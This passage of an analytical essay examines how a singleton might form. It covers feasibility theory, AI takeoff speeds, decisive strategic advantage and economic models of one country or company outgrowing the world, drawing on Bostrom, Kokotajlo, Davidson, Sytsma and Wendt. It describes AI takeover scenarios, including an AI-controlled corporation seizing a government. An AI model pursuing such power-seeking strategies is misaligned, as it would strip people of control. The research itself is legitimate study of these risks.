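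Wiens's own account adapts the production possibility frontier from economics, the boundary around everything an economy could produce with its inputs. He counts technology, institutions and motivation as inputs, as well as money. People can convert some of these resources into others or invest them, such as by using political will now to build an institution that makes cooperation easier later. A state of affairs is feasible only if people could bring it about with some stock of resources they could obtain through such conversions and investments.

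All the requirements have to be met together. A disarmament treaty might need both trustworthy inspectors and large majorities in a dozen parliaments. Diplomats could perhaps get either, but not both if they could win over the parliaments only by promising weak inspections. A path may therefore be infeasible even though every step looks feasible on its own.

Wiens includes motivation partly because of what he calls problems of assurance. Decent and sensible governments may be unable to bring themselves to cooperate when the stakes are high and they can't rely on others to do the same. He thinks the collapse of international economic cooperation between the world wars was probably an example. Any test that assumes everyone tries to cooperate will miss such cases.

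The standard objection to Wiens's account is that it counts flukes as feasible. In some possible future that starts from today's resources, one person wins ten lotteries in a day, but that future is hardly feasible. Wiens replies that he offers only a necessary condition, so a future can meet it without being feasible. In *“Actual” Does Not Imply “Feasible”*, Southwood and Wiens argue that an event's having happened doesn't prove it was feasible beforehand, because it might have been a fluke. They are answering a common argument that a world state may be feasible because the abolition of the slave trade also once seemed impossible and still happened.

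If they are right, the first singleton could arrive by a path that was never feasible. Suppose that fifty laboratories are each looking for a discovery that would let them take over the world, and that each has an independent 2 per cent chance of finding it. No single laboratory is likely to succeed, but there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will. A forecaster who ruled out every unlikely project would probably rule out one that succeeds. Hoffman himself observes that new insights are hard to predict, because knowing what an insight will be is almost the same as having it.

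### Feasible for whom

The example of the fifty laboratories also shows that an outcome can be likely for a group without being likely for any one member. Silva similarly thinks that resources should be counted agent by agent. For example, a senator who wants a healthcare bill to pass can vote for it, while a group of volunteers needs time and money to persuade other people.

The same event can be feasible or infeasible depending on which agent is considered. Suppose a president would like to conquer the world but her officers would refuse the order. Conquest is infeasible for the president because her officers' refusal would make her fail if she tried. For the state, however, the officers' reluctance is part of its own motivation. Under the conditional test, an agent's own motivation doesn't affect feasibility, so conquest counts as feasible for the state.

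A treaty to found a world federation presents the opposite problem, since all the states together could make one but no state could do it alone. If every government tried, success would be quite likely, because the treaty would need little beyond their consent and competent drafting. The hard part is getting them all to try, which the test takes for granted. Brennan and Southwood recognize a version of this problem. People who say "we ought to" often have somebody else in mind, so the two insist that "we" must refer to the same agent when one asks what is feasible and what ought to be done.

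The states of the world, however, are not obviously an agent. Southwood points out that the usual accounts of feasibility assume an agent, so they must treat a claim about a disunited group as false or meaningless, or translate it into claims about the members. He thinks both options have real drawbacks. Many political questions are about whether a disunited group can become united, and even if each member can do her part, they may not be able to work together. *Feasibility*, an article on individual and collective action, goes further and argues that some collective demands that seem feasible are not.

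Estlund illustrates the moral side of this with two doctors, Slice and Patch. A patient will die unless Slice operates and Patch stitches the wound, but surgery without stitching would make the death agonising. Each doctor will go golfing whatever the other does. Slice is therefore right not to cut, Patch has nothing to stitch, and the patient dies although the doctors together could have saved him. Estlund concludes that a moral requirement can apply to two people together without applying to either one. Disarmament has the same structure, since a state that gives up its weapons while others keep theirs may be worse off than if it had kept its own.

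Near-unanimity may not be enough either. If each of 193 states had a 99 per cent chance of ratifying a treaty, independently of the others, the chance that all would ratify would be only about 14 per cent. Governments react to one another's decisions, which could raise or lower that chance. Staying outside becomes more isolating as others join, but the last state to sign can also demand large concessions. A federation could start without a few small states and pressure them afterwards, but then it would not have formed purely by negotiation.

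### Hoffman's three cases

Hoffman bases his own classification on a simple model in which every agent tries to increase its power as quickly as it can. A singleton may be infeasible or require prohibitive resources. It may be so feasible that one is likely to form even if nobody sets out to create it, or it may be feasible only with extraordinary effort.

His discussion of AI projects suggests what separates these cases. If the most profitable thing to do with a better algorithm is to sell it at once, rivals buy whatever the leader invents, no project gets far ahead, and a singleton is hard to form. If projects instead keep their advances to themselves, and each gain in intelligence makes the next one more profitable, the leader does best commercially by putting everything into improving its own AI. It may then end up in control of the world simply by pursuing profit. In an intermediate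 case, the leader can keep its advances secret, but beyond some point more research costs more than it earns. A profit-seeking firm would stop there. To form a singleton, it would have to keep spending long after research stopped being profitable.

"Infeasible or prohibitively expensive" combines two of the senses above, a path that nobody could follow and one that would require more sacrifice than anyone would accept. The second kind of path could open if it came to require less sacrifice or if somebody appeared who wanted power more than others did. The conditional test doesn't apply when a singleton forms by default, because nobody is trying to create one.

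All three cases describe agents that chase short-term gains, but foresight can move a path from one case to another. If a singleton would take an extraordinary effort, a government or a wealthy individual may see that controlling the world would repay the investment, and fund a project that the market would not. If a singleton is coming by default, those who see it coming can act against it. They might strengthen computer security so that an AI can't seize other people's machines, regulate against an AI monopoly, or hire away the leading project's best researchers. This depends on finding the leader early enough. Negotiation can also reduce the effort needed to form a singleton. In one of Hoffman's examples, an AI holds 30 per cent of the resources that it and its rival have between them. It surrenders without a fight, and in return the winner changes its own goals so that it will spend up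 to 30 per cent of those resources on what the loser wanted.

Beliefs about other people's plans can matter as much as technology. Hoffman argues that if even one project thinks a singleton is worth the investment, the others have a reason to race in self-defence, even if they all think that project is mistaken. For example, suppose two powers each value control of the world at 100, their present share of a multipolar world at 60, and being ruled by the other at 0. Racing lowers a power's payoff by 35. A power that races alone has an 80 per cent chance of taking control, and each has a 40 per cent chance if both race. If neither takes control, both keep their present shares.

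| | The other power stays out | The other power races |
|---|---|---|
| Stay out | 60 | 12 |
| Race | 57 | 17 |

If each power expects the other to stay out, both stay out, and the path to conquest remains unused. But if either thinks there is more than a three-in-eight chance that the other will race, it does better by racing too. A false rumour could therefore start the race without any change in technology or aims. Secrecy makes such fears harder to dispel, and Hoffman notes that projects also have to worry about rivals they have never heard of. A coalition that shared its discoveries and policed its members could keep them from racing. The chances that a path will be tried and will succeed therefore depend partly on what people believe about it, and those beliefs can change much faster than weapons or institutions.

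### Three paths compared

The five senses of "feasible" give quite different results for three well-known kinds of path. In a negotiated world federation, states agree to hand over their armies and some power to tax. In technological dominance, one state gains a decisive strategic advantage and uses it. A convergence of values is Bostrom's example of a singleton that forms without a ruler. The entries in the table apply the definitions to these outlines and are not forecasts.

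| Sense of "feasible" | Negotiated world federation | One state's technological dominance | Convergence of values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physically possible | Yes | Yes, as far as anyone knows | Yes |
| Technically reachable | Probably, since treaties, courts and inspectors already exist | Unknown until somebody has the technology | Unclear, since nobody can list the steps |
| Worth its cost to someone | Yes, for states that fear war more than they value independence | Yes, for rulers who want control enough to risk war | Perhaps for people whose values would spread |
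| Likely to succeed if tried | Yes if every state tries, no if only one does | Depends on the state's lead and its rivals' response | Hard to apply, since no agent can try on everyone's behalf |
| Likely to be tried and to succeed | No, while major powers refuse to give up their armies | Depends on what the state wants and what it fears | Could happen without anyone trying |

The federation's mixed result is the biggest problem for Hoffman's claim. If "we" means all the world's governments, a federation would probably succeed if tried, and it could be very quick. The conference that wrote the United Nations Charter opened in April 1945, and the Charter came into force that October. A real federation would be much harder to design, but governments that all wanted one could perhaps create it within ten years. It might then be the fastest feasible path of the three, and following Hoffman's rule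 would mean ignoring the other two. That is bad advice while hardly any government is trying to found a federation.

Convergence of values is awkward in another way, because it could happen without anyone planning it. People can campaign for their values, but trade, migration and argument could also gradually bring about a worldwide convergence. Southwood makes a similar point about democracy in Equatorial Guinea, which might have a realistic chance only if its institutions evolved gradually. He suspects that feasibility in politics needs an account that does not presuppose an agent. For forecasting, it is simpler to drop the condition about trying in such cases and ask how likely the outcome is.

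### The dilemma

Hoffman's claim is false if "feasible" means "would succeed if tried". The reluctant state's conquest is then the fastest feasible path, but it hardly affects the result because the government will almost certainly not try it. The claim is also false under the weaker senses, since a path can be possible, reachable or worthwhile for someone without anybody following it.

If "feasible" instead means "will be followed to its end unless another singleton forms first", the claim is nearly true by definition, provided that the first singleton lasts. It amounts to little more than the statement that the first singleton to form will be the first, and it doesn't help us find out which path will lead to it.

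Defining a feasible path as one that is "likely to be tried and to succeed" does not quite guarantee even this, because one of the fifty laboratories might make its discovery before any of the likely paths was complete. The claim is true by definition only if a feasible path is one that will be tried and will succeed, and nobody can know beforehand which paths people will follow to the end.

Hoffman could avoid the dilemma by keeping the conditional test and adding a premise about behaviour, that if a path is likely to succeed and its benefits to some party outweigh its drawbacks, that party will try it. The claim would then be empirical and might be true. The premise is safer to assume for his agents without foresight than for governments. The American atomic monopoly after 1945 is an obvious historical test case.

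A more modest repair is to drop the word "only" and weight the fastest path by the chance that somebody will follow it successfully. It would be reasonable to concentrate almost entirely on that path if the chance were 95 per cent, but at 1.8 per cent it would be one remote possibility among several. This weighting extends Gilabert and Lawford-Smith's scalar notion of feasibility by counting the agent's own motivation as well as everyone else's.

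That extension suits an outside forecaster but not the agent itself. A government deciding whether to seize control of the world can't dismiss conquest as infeasible by assuming it won't try, since that is what it is deciding. It should judge its own options by whether they would succeed if tried, and other governments' options also by how likely they are to be tried. So a government considering conquest can properly count it as feasible while everyone else counts it as a remote possibility.

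## How speed decides whether one party can take control

A bid for control is more likely to succeed if it is complete before rivals can match it. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* therefore compares how long the leading project's transition to superintelligence takes with how far ahead it is of the next project. If the transition takes less time than the lead, the front-runner finishes before its rival starts. If it takes much longer, both projects are in transition at the same time, and the front-runner may never be far enough ahead to overpower the other.

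Bostrom considers three takeoff speeds. A fast takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, so two projects are very unlikely to be going through one at the same time, and the first to start will probably gain a decisive strategic advantage. A slow takeoff lasts many years or decades. Several projects could go through it together and become enormously more capable without any of them getting far ahead. A moderate takeoff, over months or a few years, could have either outcome, because the leads that Grace reports from past technology races are about that long.

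For example, suppose a project's capability grows at a steady percentage rate until it is a million times greater, while a rival follows the same course six months behind.

| Transition duration | Leader's advantage when it finishes |
|---|---|
| One week | 1,000,000 times |
| One year | 1,000 times |
| Five years | 4 times |
| Twenty years | 1.4 times |

Accelerating growth widens the leader's advantage over a rival. Grace summarizes Bostrom as saying that a project that starts just behind the leader may still be far inferior when the leader reaches superintelligence. Suppose the rival is six months behind, the first tenfold gain takes two years, and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The leader then becomes a million times more capable in about 3.9 years. At that point the rival is still on its third tenfold gain, and the leader is about 1,300 times as capable as the rival.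 If the leader had made the same total gain at a steady growth rate over the same period, it would be only about six times as capable as the rival.

A rival can shorten the lead by stealing the leader's code. Bostrom thought that even a project watching the leader closely might need months to switch to the leader's approach. Larks, a member of Grace's reading group, replied that anyone who had the leader's code could just run it. If so, the lead lasts only as long as a rival needs to steal the code, and a takeoff would have to be very fast to finish in that time.

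Paul Christiano, in a guest contribution to Grace's summary, doubted that a small group could get far enough ahead. He argued that a small group with a new technology usually still does research more slowly than everyone else combined, and that it tends to sell the technology because an invention is worth more when more people use it. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. Another reader answered that the team would only have to outmatch the world's armies, or that it could steal what others produced. Christiano thought it more likely that others would seize a very productive firm's assets than that the firm would rob everyone else. He accepted that a very fast and surprising jump could change this, so his objection is mainly to the idea that a small group could take control during a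 gradual transition.

### Kokotajlo's argument from the Industrial Revolution

Christiano expected the future to be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepted this forecast for the sake of argument but still thought there was at least a 30 per cent chance that a single project would become able to take over the world, whether or not it chose to.

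He starts with military history, claiming that several times in the last 300 years the strongest state could have conquered the entire world as it was 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and later ships made those steamships obsolete. He compares countries using the Elo ratings from chess, where a player rated 400 points above another wins about 90 per cent of the time. He guesses that the Germany of 1939 was about 400 points above both Poland and the whole world of 1910. But no great power ever got 30 years ahead of the others, because several were always near the front and kept one another in check.

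He reasons that if progress is 10 to 100 times faster, the lead a project needs shrinks in proportion, from 30 years to between 0.3 and 3 years. Leads of that length are common in technology.

The comparison with past armies is weaker than the one with past ships. A Germany transported to 1910 would have lost its foreign suppliers of fuel and materials, and it might have run out of both before it could conquer much with its better tanks. Kokotajlo says he is not a historian. The 30-year figure also comes from great powers, which already held a large part of the world's resources. A country with a tenth of world output needs little more than two doublings to reach half of today's total, while a firm with a hundred-thousandth needs almost sixteen, so a lead that would be decisive for the country might not be enough for the firm.

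Kokotajlo uses a simple model to explain how a project could get so far ahead. In this model, a project can pull ahead of every other project without innovating faster than the rest of the world combined. Each project can publish its discoveries or hoard them, and it can use everybody's published discoveries as well as its own secrets. Suppose the leader makes 12 discoveries a year and its nearest rival makes 10, both hoard them all, and the rest of the world publishes 200. After five years, the leader can use 1,060 discoveries and the rival 1,050. The leader has more than anyone else, although it makes only about 5 per cent of the discoveries. The gap grows faster if having more discoveries also helps a project make new ones.

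The leader has to keep its secrets. Kokotajlo expects leaks and spying to speed up much less than research, because spies will still be human and firms and governments will work much as they do now. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project but didn't build a bomb until four years after the United States. He also doesn't expect the leader to need to sell its inventions to survive. In 2019, DeepMind was losing roughly a billion dollars a year, and its parent company was still funding it. England tried and failed to keep its early industrial machinery from going abroad, but he thinks far more leaks from a whole economy than from one AI project.

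In his scenario, the leading AI companies "go quiet" and the front-runner's lead narrows from one year to six months. He says that six months would by then be like 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. But a speed-up of 10 to 100 times would make six months equivalent to 5 to 50 years, so the lead would pass his own 30-year test only if progress were at least 60 times faster.

### How a growing lead can shrink

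A few months later, Kokotajlo realised that he had confused two ways of measuring a lead, as he explains in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage). A lead in ideas is how many more ideas the front-runner can use. A lead in clock time is how long the rival will take to have as many ideas as the front-runner has now. A front-runner's lead in ideas can grow while its lead in clock time shrinks.

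He compares two projects that share nothing to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. If both accelerate at two metres per second squared, the first is 9 metres ahead when the second sets off and 69 metres ahead ten seconds later, but the second car is always three seconds behind. Public research is like a strong wind that pushes both cars equally. If the wind provides 90 per cent of the first car's acceleration, that car's lead in distance still grows slightly, but its lead in time shrinks a lot, because the wind carries the second car forward too.

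Suppose the front-runner has 300 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival gains 100 a year, mostly from published work. The rival is then three years behind. Some years later, public research is running ten times faster and the front-runner's advantage has grown to 400 ideas. The rival now gains 1,000 ideas a year, so it is less than five months behind. Kokotajlo's standard for a decisive lead is 30 years of progress at the old pace, which here is 3,000 ideas, and the front-runner is far short of that. He concluded that if the leader produces only a small part of the progress, keeping a three-year lead throughout a soft takeoff is almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

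Kokotajlo's review suggests that a corporation doing 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably get a decisive advantage. A small extension of his model can test whether 30 per cent is enough. Suppose that a share *s* of the new ideas the leader uses are its own secrets and the rival gets only the rest. In the long run the rival has 1 − *s* times as many ideas as the leader, which puts it log₂(1/(1 − *s*)) doublings behind. That is 0.15 doublings at a share of 10 per cent, about half a doubling at 30 per cent and one doubling at 50 per cent. So 30 per cent is enough if 30 years of industrial progress amounted to half a doubling of useful ideas. If it amounted to a full doubling, the leader has to produce half of all the ideas it uses, which is close to the condition that the 2019 argument was meant to avoid.

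One reader of the review thought the main claim still held despite the flaw, since a soft takeoff could still produce a decisive advantage. Kokotajlo agreed that it could, but he thought his argument now supported nearly the opposite conclusion, because shared progress automatically makes such an advantage less likely. He still held that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be decisive and that such leads are fairly common. He also thought a decisive advantage was probably more likely this time than in the past, because leaks and spying would not speed up as much as technology.

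When another reader asked whether the ability to take over should depend on a lead measured in ideas rather than clock time, he conceded that his model was "a bit janky" and that a better one might use ideas.

Christiano agreed that a major power could pull ahead technologically and then win a war easily, and that this would take less and less time as progress accelerated. He doubted that smaller bodies such as companies could do the same. Kokotajlo replied in the review that small groups often gain control of large ones. He imagined a corporation, already controlled by its AIs, taking over the American government through lobbying, activism and perhaps "some skullduggery". A small project could win this way without outproducing a great power, but it would still have to take control before the government recognised what was happening.

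### Could one country outgrow the rest?

A country might dominate the world without attacking anyone, just by growing its economy faster than all the others. Tom Davidson examines this possibility in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) and calls his conclusions tentative.

When all economies grow at the same exponential rate, their relative sizes stay the same. If the American economy is eight times the size of the British one, it remains eight times the size. Davidson thinks AGI could change this by making it possible to turn output into more labour, which would produce more output, and so on. Growth would then get faster as an economy got larger. (He notes that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.) In the simplest version, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size, and its output at time *t* is

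*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

where *Y*₀ is its output at the start and *k* is a constant. The denominator reaches zero, and output becomes infinite, at *t* = 1/(*kY*₀). No real economy could do this, so the equation can only describe the period before growth meets some limit. But a larger economy has an earlier date of divergence.

If the leader starts with an output of 60 and the follower with 40, the leader is one and a half times as large. When 90 per cent of the time to the point at which the leader's output becomes infinite has passed, its denominator has fallen to 0.1 and its output is 600. The follower's denominator is 1 − 0.9 × 40/60, or 0.4, so its output is 100 and the leader is six times as large. When 99 per cent of the time has passed, the outputs are 6,000 and 118.

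This is the same situation as the two cars without the wind. If the leader's divergence is 30 years away, the follower's is 45 years away, and the follower reaches every size exactly 15 years after the leader. As growth speeds up, that fixed 15-year lag leaves the follower further and further behind in size.

Countries that trade with one another grow as a single unit, so the relevant size is that of the trading bloc. The United States has about a quarter of world output, and the countries with the other three quarters could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. He thinks the United States could pass half if it leads in AI, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. A share of a quarter can't rise eightfold, but the American economy is now a third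 the size of the rest of the world's, and multiplying that ratio by eight gives a share of 73 per cent. The United States and its allies together already have more than half of world output.

A party with a bare majority would have to grow enormously, though. Under the equation, an economy that starts with 60 per cent of combined output has to grow 196-fold to reach 99 per cent, and one that starts with 51 per cent has to grow about 2,400-fold. Domination therefore becomes possible in principle above 50 per cent, but a party just over that threshold might reach some physical limit long before it dominated anyone.

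No country is self-sufficient. Advanced chips depend on essential steps in many countries, and if the United States suddenly stopped trading, it would have to rediscover what firms such as the Dutch machine maker ASML already know. Davidson imagines a break in trade that cuts everyone's output to a third, which leaves the leader's share unchanged. The leader could also withdraw gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get trade terms that let it keep pulling ahead.

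The assumption of equal losses matters because the leader would lose its majority if its output fell from 60 to 15 while the others' fell only from 40 to 20. Timing also matters. Cutting the leader's output to a third at the start, with divergence 30 years away, would delay divergence by 60 years. The same cut once the leader had grown to 600, with three years left, would delay divergence by only six years. This supports Davidson's view that the loss could be small and brief, but only for a leader that waits until growth is already very fast.

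*Diffusion.* Davidson finds the objection that the leader's technology would spread to rivals fairly convincing. The leader has to discover new technologies, while other countries can copy them, as Japan and China did when they grew faster than the United States in the twentieth century. OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model included a graph of how performance improved as the model used more computing to answer, and this made such systems much easier to reproduce. Rivals can also train their models on the outputs of the leader's AI, or buy its robots and take them apart.

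The leader's own firms would also be an obstacle. AI can do the thinking, but most of the world's factories, raw materials and manual workers are outside the United States. American companies would compete to sell AI services to, say, German manufacturers, and the resulting robots would be in Germany. To prevent this, the government would have to forbid many profitable sales, which Davidson expects only in unusual circumstances, such as a coup by a small group or a joint attempt by the United States and its allies to outgrow authoritarian countries.

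Under the growth equation, partial diffusion means that the leader must grow much more to dominate. If the follower's growth rate is halfway between the leader's rate and the rate its own size would produce, the leader still pulls ahead. But to go from 60 to 99 per cent of the total, it must grow about 38,000-fold, rather than the 196-fold needed without diffusion. If the follower always grows as fast as the leader, their shares never change. If it grows faster, as countries that are catching up often do, the leader's share falls. Even partial diffusion can therefore prevent domination if growth reaches its limits before the leader has pulled away.

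If 51 of 100 equally rich people form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, they set a precedent, and 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc. Davidson answers that they might take the risk, or use AI to make binding promises not to split again. He finds it more convincing that a common ideology could hold the bloc together, and that a single country's government could stop part of its economy from breaking away. The answer about government is strong for one country but much weaker for an alliance, which is the kind of party most likely to start with a majority.

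Limits to growth create a further difficulty for the leader. If both economies stop growing at 600, the leader gets there after 27 years and the follower after 42, and the two are equal from then on. Davidson points out that resources in space could change this. Only about a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so there may be room for output to grow a billionfold. A country with 90 per cent of world output might take 90 per cent of the solar system's resources while it was ahead, and others could not catch up afterwards by copying its technology. Taking resources in proportion to output would only make existing dominance permanent, however. For a country to become dominant this way, it would have to arrive first and take far more than its share, and Davidson leaves open whether it could.

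Davidson also asks whether a single company could outgrow the world, which he thinks is unlikely but surprisingly plausible. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI, and then more than half of the world's physical capital, which is worth about $400 trillion. If it started with $1 trillion of capital that could copy itself every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. But he has estimated that the doubling time just after AGI would be about a year. At that rate, the company would have only about $1.7 trillion after nine months. He has since added that it is better to consider the capabilities reached after an explosive improvement in AI software, and that these make the company's success more plausible.

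### Testing the feedbacks

Davidson's equation assumes that larger economies grow faster. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) instead asks which feedbacks would make a lead grow and which would make it fade. He defines a decisive economic advantage as a situation in which an early lead in AI reinforces itself until the follower can't restore the balance within any useful time. The definition concerns the leader's capacity to dominate, regardless of what it intends to do with that capacity.

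The model has a leading and a following bloc and tracks three gaps between them. They are the quality of their AI (*x*), how widely each uses it in the economy (*z*), and the hardware available to run it (*h*). Each gap is a logarithm, so zero means that the blocs are equal. Once the leader's initial head start has ended, the gaps change each year as follows, with some of Sytsma's symbols simplified:

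*x*′ = *ax* + *β* × min(*z*, *h*)

*z*′ = *bz* + *ρx* − *τ* × max(*z* − *h*, 0)

*h*′ = *ch* + *μy*

Here *y* is the income gap, which depends on quality, deployment and capital. When *a*, *b* and *c* are negative, the gaps shrink as the follower copies and invests. For example, if *a* is −0.14 and nothing else affects the quality gap, it halves in about five years. The other terms are feedbacks. Wider use of AI produces experience that improves it (*β*), better AI gets used more widely (*ρ*), higher income pays for more hardware (*μ*), and too little hardware holds deployment back (*τ*).

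Sytsma identifies three ways for a lead to become self-reinforcing:

- In an intelligence explosion, *a* is positive. Better AI helps to build still better AI, so the quality gap feeds itself.
- In a development flywheel, *a* and *b* are negative but *βρ* is larger than *ab*. If *a* and *b* are both −0.2, the gaps fade when *β* and *ρ* are 0.1, since 0.01 is less than 0.04, and grow when they are 0.3.
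- In a hardware-reinvestment loop, hardware is scarce, but the leader's higher income lets it build more than its rival can. With investment that adjusts quickly, this happens when *βμ* is larger than *a*(*c* + *μ*). A shortage that first slows the leader down can therefore end up protecting it.

Slow investment delays the widening of the income gap. When hardware is plentiful, slow investment does not prevent the widening, because the feedback between quality and deployment continues even when capital builds up slowly.

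Sytsma then ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, drawing most parameters at random from wide ranges. The leader had a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and capital adjusted quickly or slowly. He counted how often the gap was the kind that fades and how often the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's. The table omits runs that diverged without reaching a hundredfold gap.

| Head start | Gap fades, fast capital | Gap fades, slow capital | Hundredfold gap, fast capital | Hundredfold gap, slow capital |
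|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4% | 23.6% | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 20.2% | 22.2% | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 20.6% | 20.0% | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% | 20.2% | 62.0% | 58.4% |

A longer head start hardly changes how often the gap fades, but mainly widens it in the runs that diverge. Two blocs that started equal would need growth rates about 26 percentage points apart for 20 years to produce a hundredfold gap. In the runs that diverged but didn't reach a hundredfold gap, the leader was on average only about 30 per cent richer after 20 years.

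Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 included an intelligence explosion. Another 80 got there through hardware reinvestment and two through the development flywheel. The flywheel route is rare partly because growing deployment soon runs short of hardware. Sytsma's online summary, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, puts the median time to that gap at about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one. The fastest explosions took about three years. He also finds that rivals' attempts to block the leader work much better when no explosion is under way.

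Sytsma concludes that an intelligence explosion is sufficient for a decisive economic advantage but not necessary. Sufficiency follows almost directly from the model's assumptions, because any positive *a* makes the system unstable over the ranges he uses. But a positive *a* doesn't guarantee a hundredfold gap within 20 years. He drew *a* evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had a positive value, and roughly 78 per cent of those reached a hundredfold gap. Only about 5 per cent of the other 1,500 or so did, so domination without an explosion is possible in this model but unusual within 20 years.

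The overall shares are weak evidence of how likely domination is in reality, because they depend on the ranges Sytsma draws the parameters from. If *a* were never positive, hundredfold gaps would be rare. The upper limit of *a*, 0.50, comes from an estimate that automating AI research would make software progress about four times as fast. Sytsma assumes that half of that progress matters for quality and that a quarter of the leader's speed-up remains after copying. He says that *β* and *ρ*, which he draws from between 0 and 1, have no empirical precedent.

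Sytsma acknowledges other limits too. The model assumes that AI can replace human labour completely and that people stay in control of it. It has no third countries or alliances, so it can't represent the trading blocs that are so important to Davidson's argument. Its parameters also stay constant as the gaps widen. Sytsma notes that if followers caught up faster when they were further behind, the gap would become very large but would not grow forever. It is hard to tell from a model of income alone whether that gap would still allow domination.

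### When slowness prevents domination

A slow transition protects well against one party taking control if rivals can use most of what the leader discovers and have the factories, chips and money to apply it. The leader then stays only months or years ahead while everyone's capabilities rise, as in Bostrom's slow case. Slowness also helps if growth ends before the leader can pull far enough ahead. For example, a party that needs to grow several thousandfold to dominate its rivals cannot do so if output can only grow a hundredfold.

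A slow takeoff gives much less protection against one party taking control when each advance speeds up the next and the leader keeps the benefits. Domination then comes gradually, through growth, investment and control of scarce resources, without a sudden jump that alarms everyone. A single laboratory has a good chance of taking control in a takeoff that lasts a week, but over twenty years a large state or alliance is better placed, unless the laboratory gains control of a state first.

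Even a party with 99 per cent of the world's output might not rule the world. A rival with the remaining 1 per cent might have nuclear weapons that could destroy the leader's cities. Davidson deliberately leaves aside military intervention by other countries. Once the leader was rich enough, it might build defences against these weapons, but until it removes or absorbs the rival, another path could still produce a singleton first.

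## Whether speed changes what the singleton is like

Speed can decide whether a laboratory, a state or nobody takes control of the world, but the resulting singletons might not differ in any lasting way. A world conquered in a week and one federated over three centuries might end up with much the same government, once the conqueror's heirs had learned what their subjects would tolerate. The fullest argument for this view comes from the study of international relations.

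### Wendt's fixed end

The political scientist Alexander Wendt argued in *Why a World State is Inevitable* (2003) that the international system will eventually become a world state. In his view, how quickly this happens depends on historical accident, and it could happen by many paths, with long pauses and reversals. He guessed that a world state would emerge within 100 to 200 years, but his argument doesn't depend on that figure.

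Wendt defines a state as an organisation with a monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence. To form one worldwide, countries would have to stop seeing one another as physical threats, treat an attack on one as an attack on all, and give a common authority the final decision on the use of force. They could keep their own armies, economies and local politics, and the world state would not need a single leader. In a later talk, *Why a World State is Democratically Necessary* (2015), Wendt says countries might also keep control of taxation. His world state could therefore do less than Bostrom's singleton, which controls taxation too, although an agency with sole authority over force could presumably take over taxation.

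Wendt's explanation is teleological, meaning that it explains a process by the end it tends towards. A biologist might explain an embryo's growth partly by what the adult will look like, although the embryo has no plan to become an adult. Wendt denies that this makes the future cause the present. He argues that every arrangement short of a world state is unstable, so people keep replacing arrangements until they reach one that nothing inside the system upsets.

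Part of the instability comes from weapons. Under anarchy, meaning the absence of any authority above states, countries have to compete in military technology, and war becomes more destructive. Wendt adopts the political scientist Daniel Deudney's idea that nuclear missiles make a state almost as easy to kill as a person in Hobbes's state of nature. But Wendt doesn't think this vulnerability would be enough to produce a world state. Nuclear powers can deter one another, and may prefer a stand-off to giving up their sovereignty, as they did in the Cold War. Even if everyone would be safer under a common power, each government may distrust the others too much to submit first.

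The rest comes from what Wendt, following Hegel, calls the struggle for recognition. People want others to accept them as subjects with rights, whom nobody may kill or use at will. They want this for their groups too, since foreigners who don't recognise a country can kill its citizens just for belonging to it. Wendt thinks unequal recognition is unstable because those who are denied it resist, which makes them hard to rule. It also gives the ruler little satisfaction, since he cares little for the respect of people he considers worthless. Parties that recognise one another as equals gradually come to think of themselves as a "we", and the increasing damage done by war pushes states towards doing so.

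He divides the process into five stages, which are logical problems to solve more than a historical timetable. He allows that the world might skip some stages or return to earlier ones.

| Stage | What states accept | What makes it unstable |
|---|---|---|
| System of states | Nothing, since every other state is an enemy | Conquered peoples revolt, and equal rivals wear each other out |
| Society of states | One another's sovereignty, though limited war is still legitimate | War becomes costlier, and individuals object to dying in it |
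| World society | Peaceful settlement of disputes | Nobody has a duty to help the victim of a rogue state |
| Collective security | A duty to defend one another | Any state can leave, rearm and withdraw its recognition |
| World state | A common authority that can enforce recognition | Nothing internal, according to Wendt, though outside shocks could still destroy it |

For example, suppose states A and B are at peace in a world society and state C threatens only B. If C conquers B, A's quiet border will become dangerous, so A has a selfish reason to defend B. States that form such alliances are more likely to survive, so collective security spreads.

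Great powers are the hardest case, because they gain most from answering to nobody. Wendt expects their advantage to erode as destructive weapons spread to small states and terrorist groups, and as weaker states federate into new great powers. He thinks they will eventually prefer enforceable law, binding on everyone, to facing a growing number of threats.

Conquest leads to the same end. An empire that refuses to recognise its subjects will eventually lose them, and the process will resume, but if it recognises them as equals, it becomes a stable world state without passing through the stages in between. Wendt argues that if the Axis powers had conquered the world in the Second World War, either their subjects would have broken up the empire or the conquerors would have had to recognise them. A fast path and a slow one would therefore lead to the same kind of government, though the fast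 one might pass through a period of tyranny.

The historical trend he cites doesn't support his guess about the date. According to one estimate, there were 600,000 independent political communities in 1000 BC. There are about 200 now, so the number has halved roughly every 260 years. At that rate, getting from 200 to one would take another 2,000 years. His guess of 100 to 200 years has to rely on newer pressures, such as nuclear weapons and economic interdependence.

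### Shannon's objection

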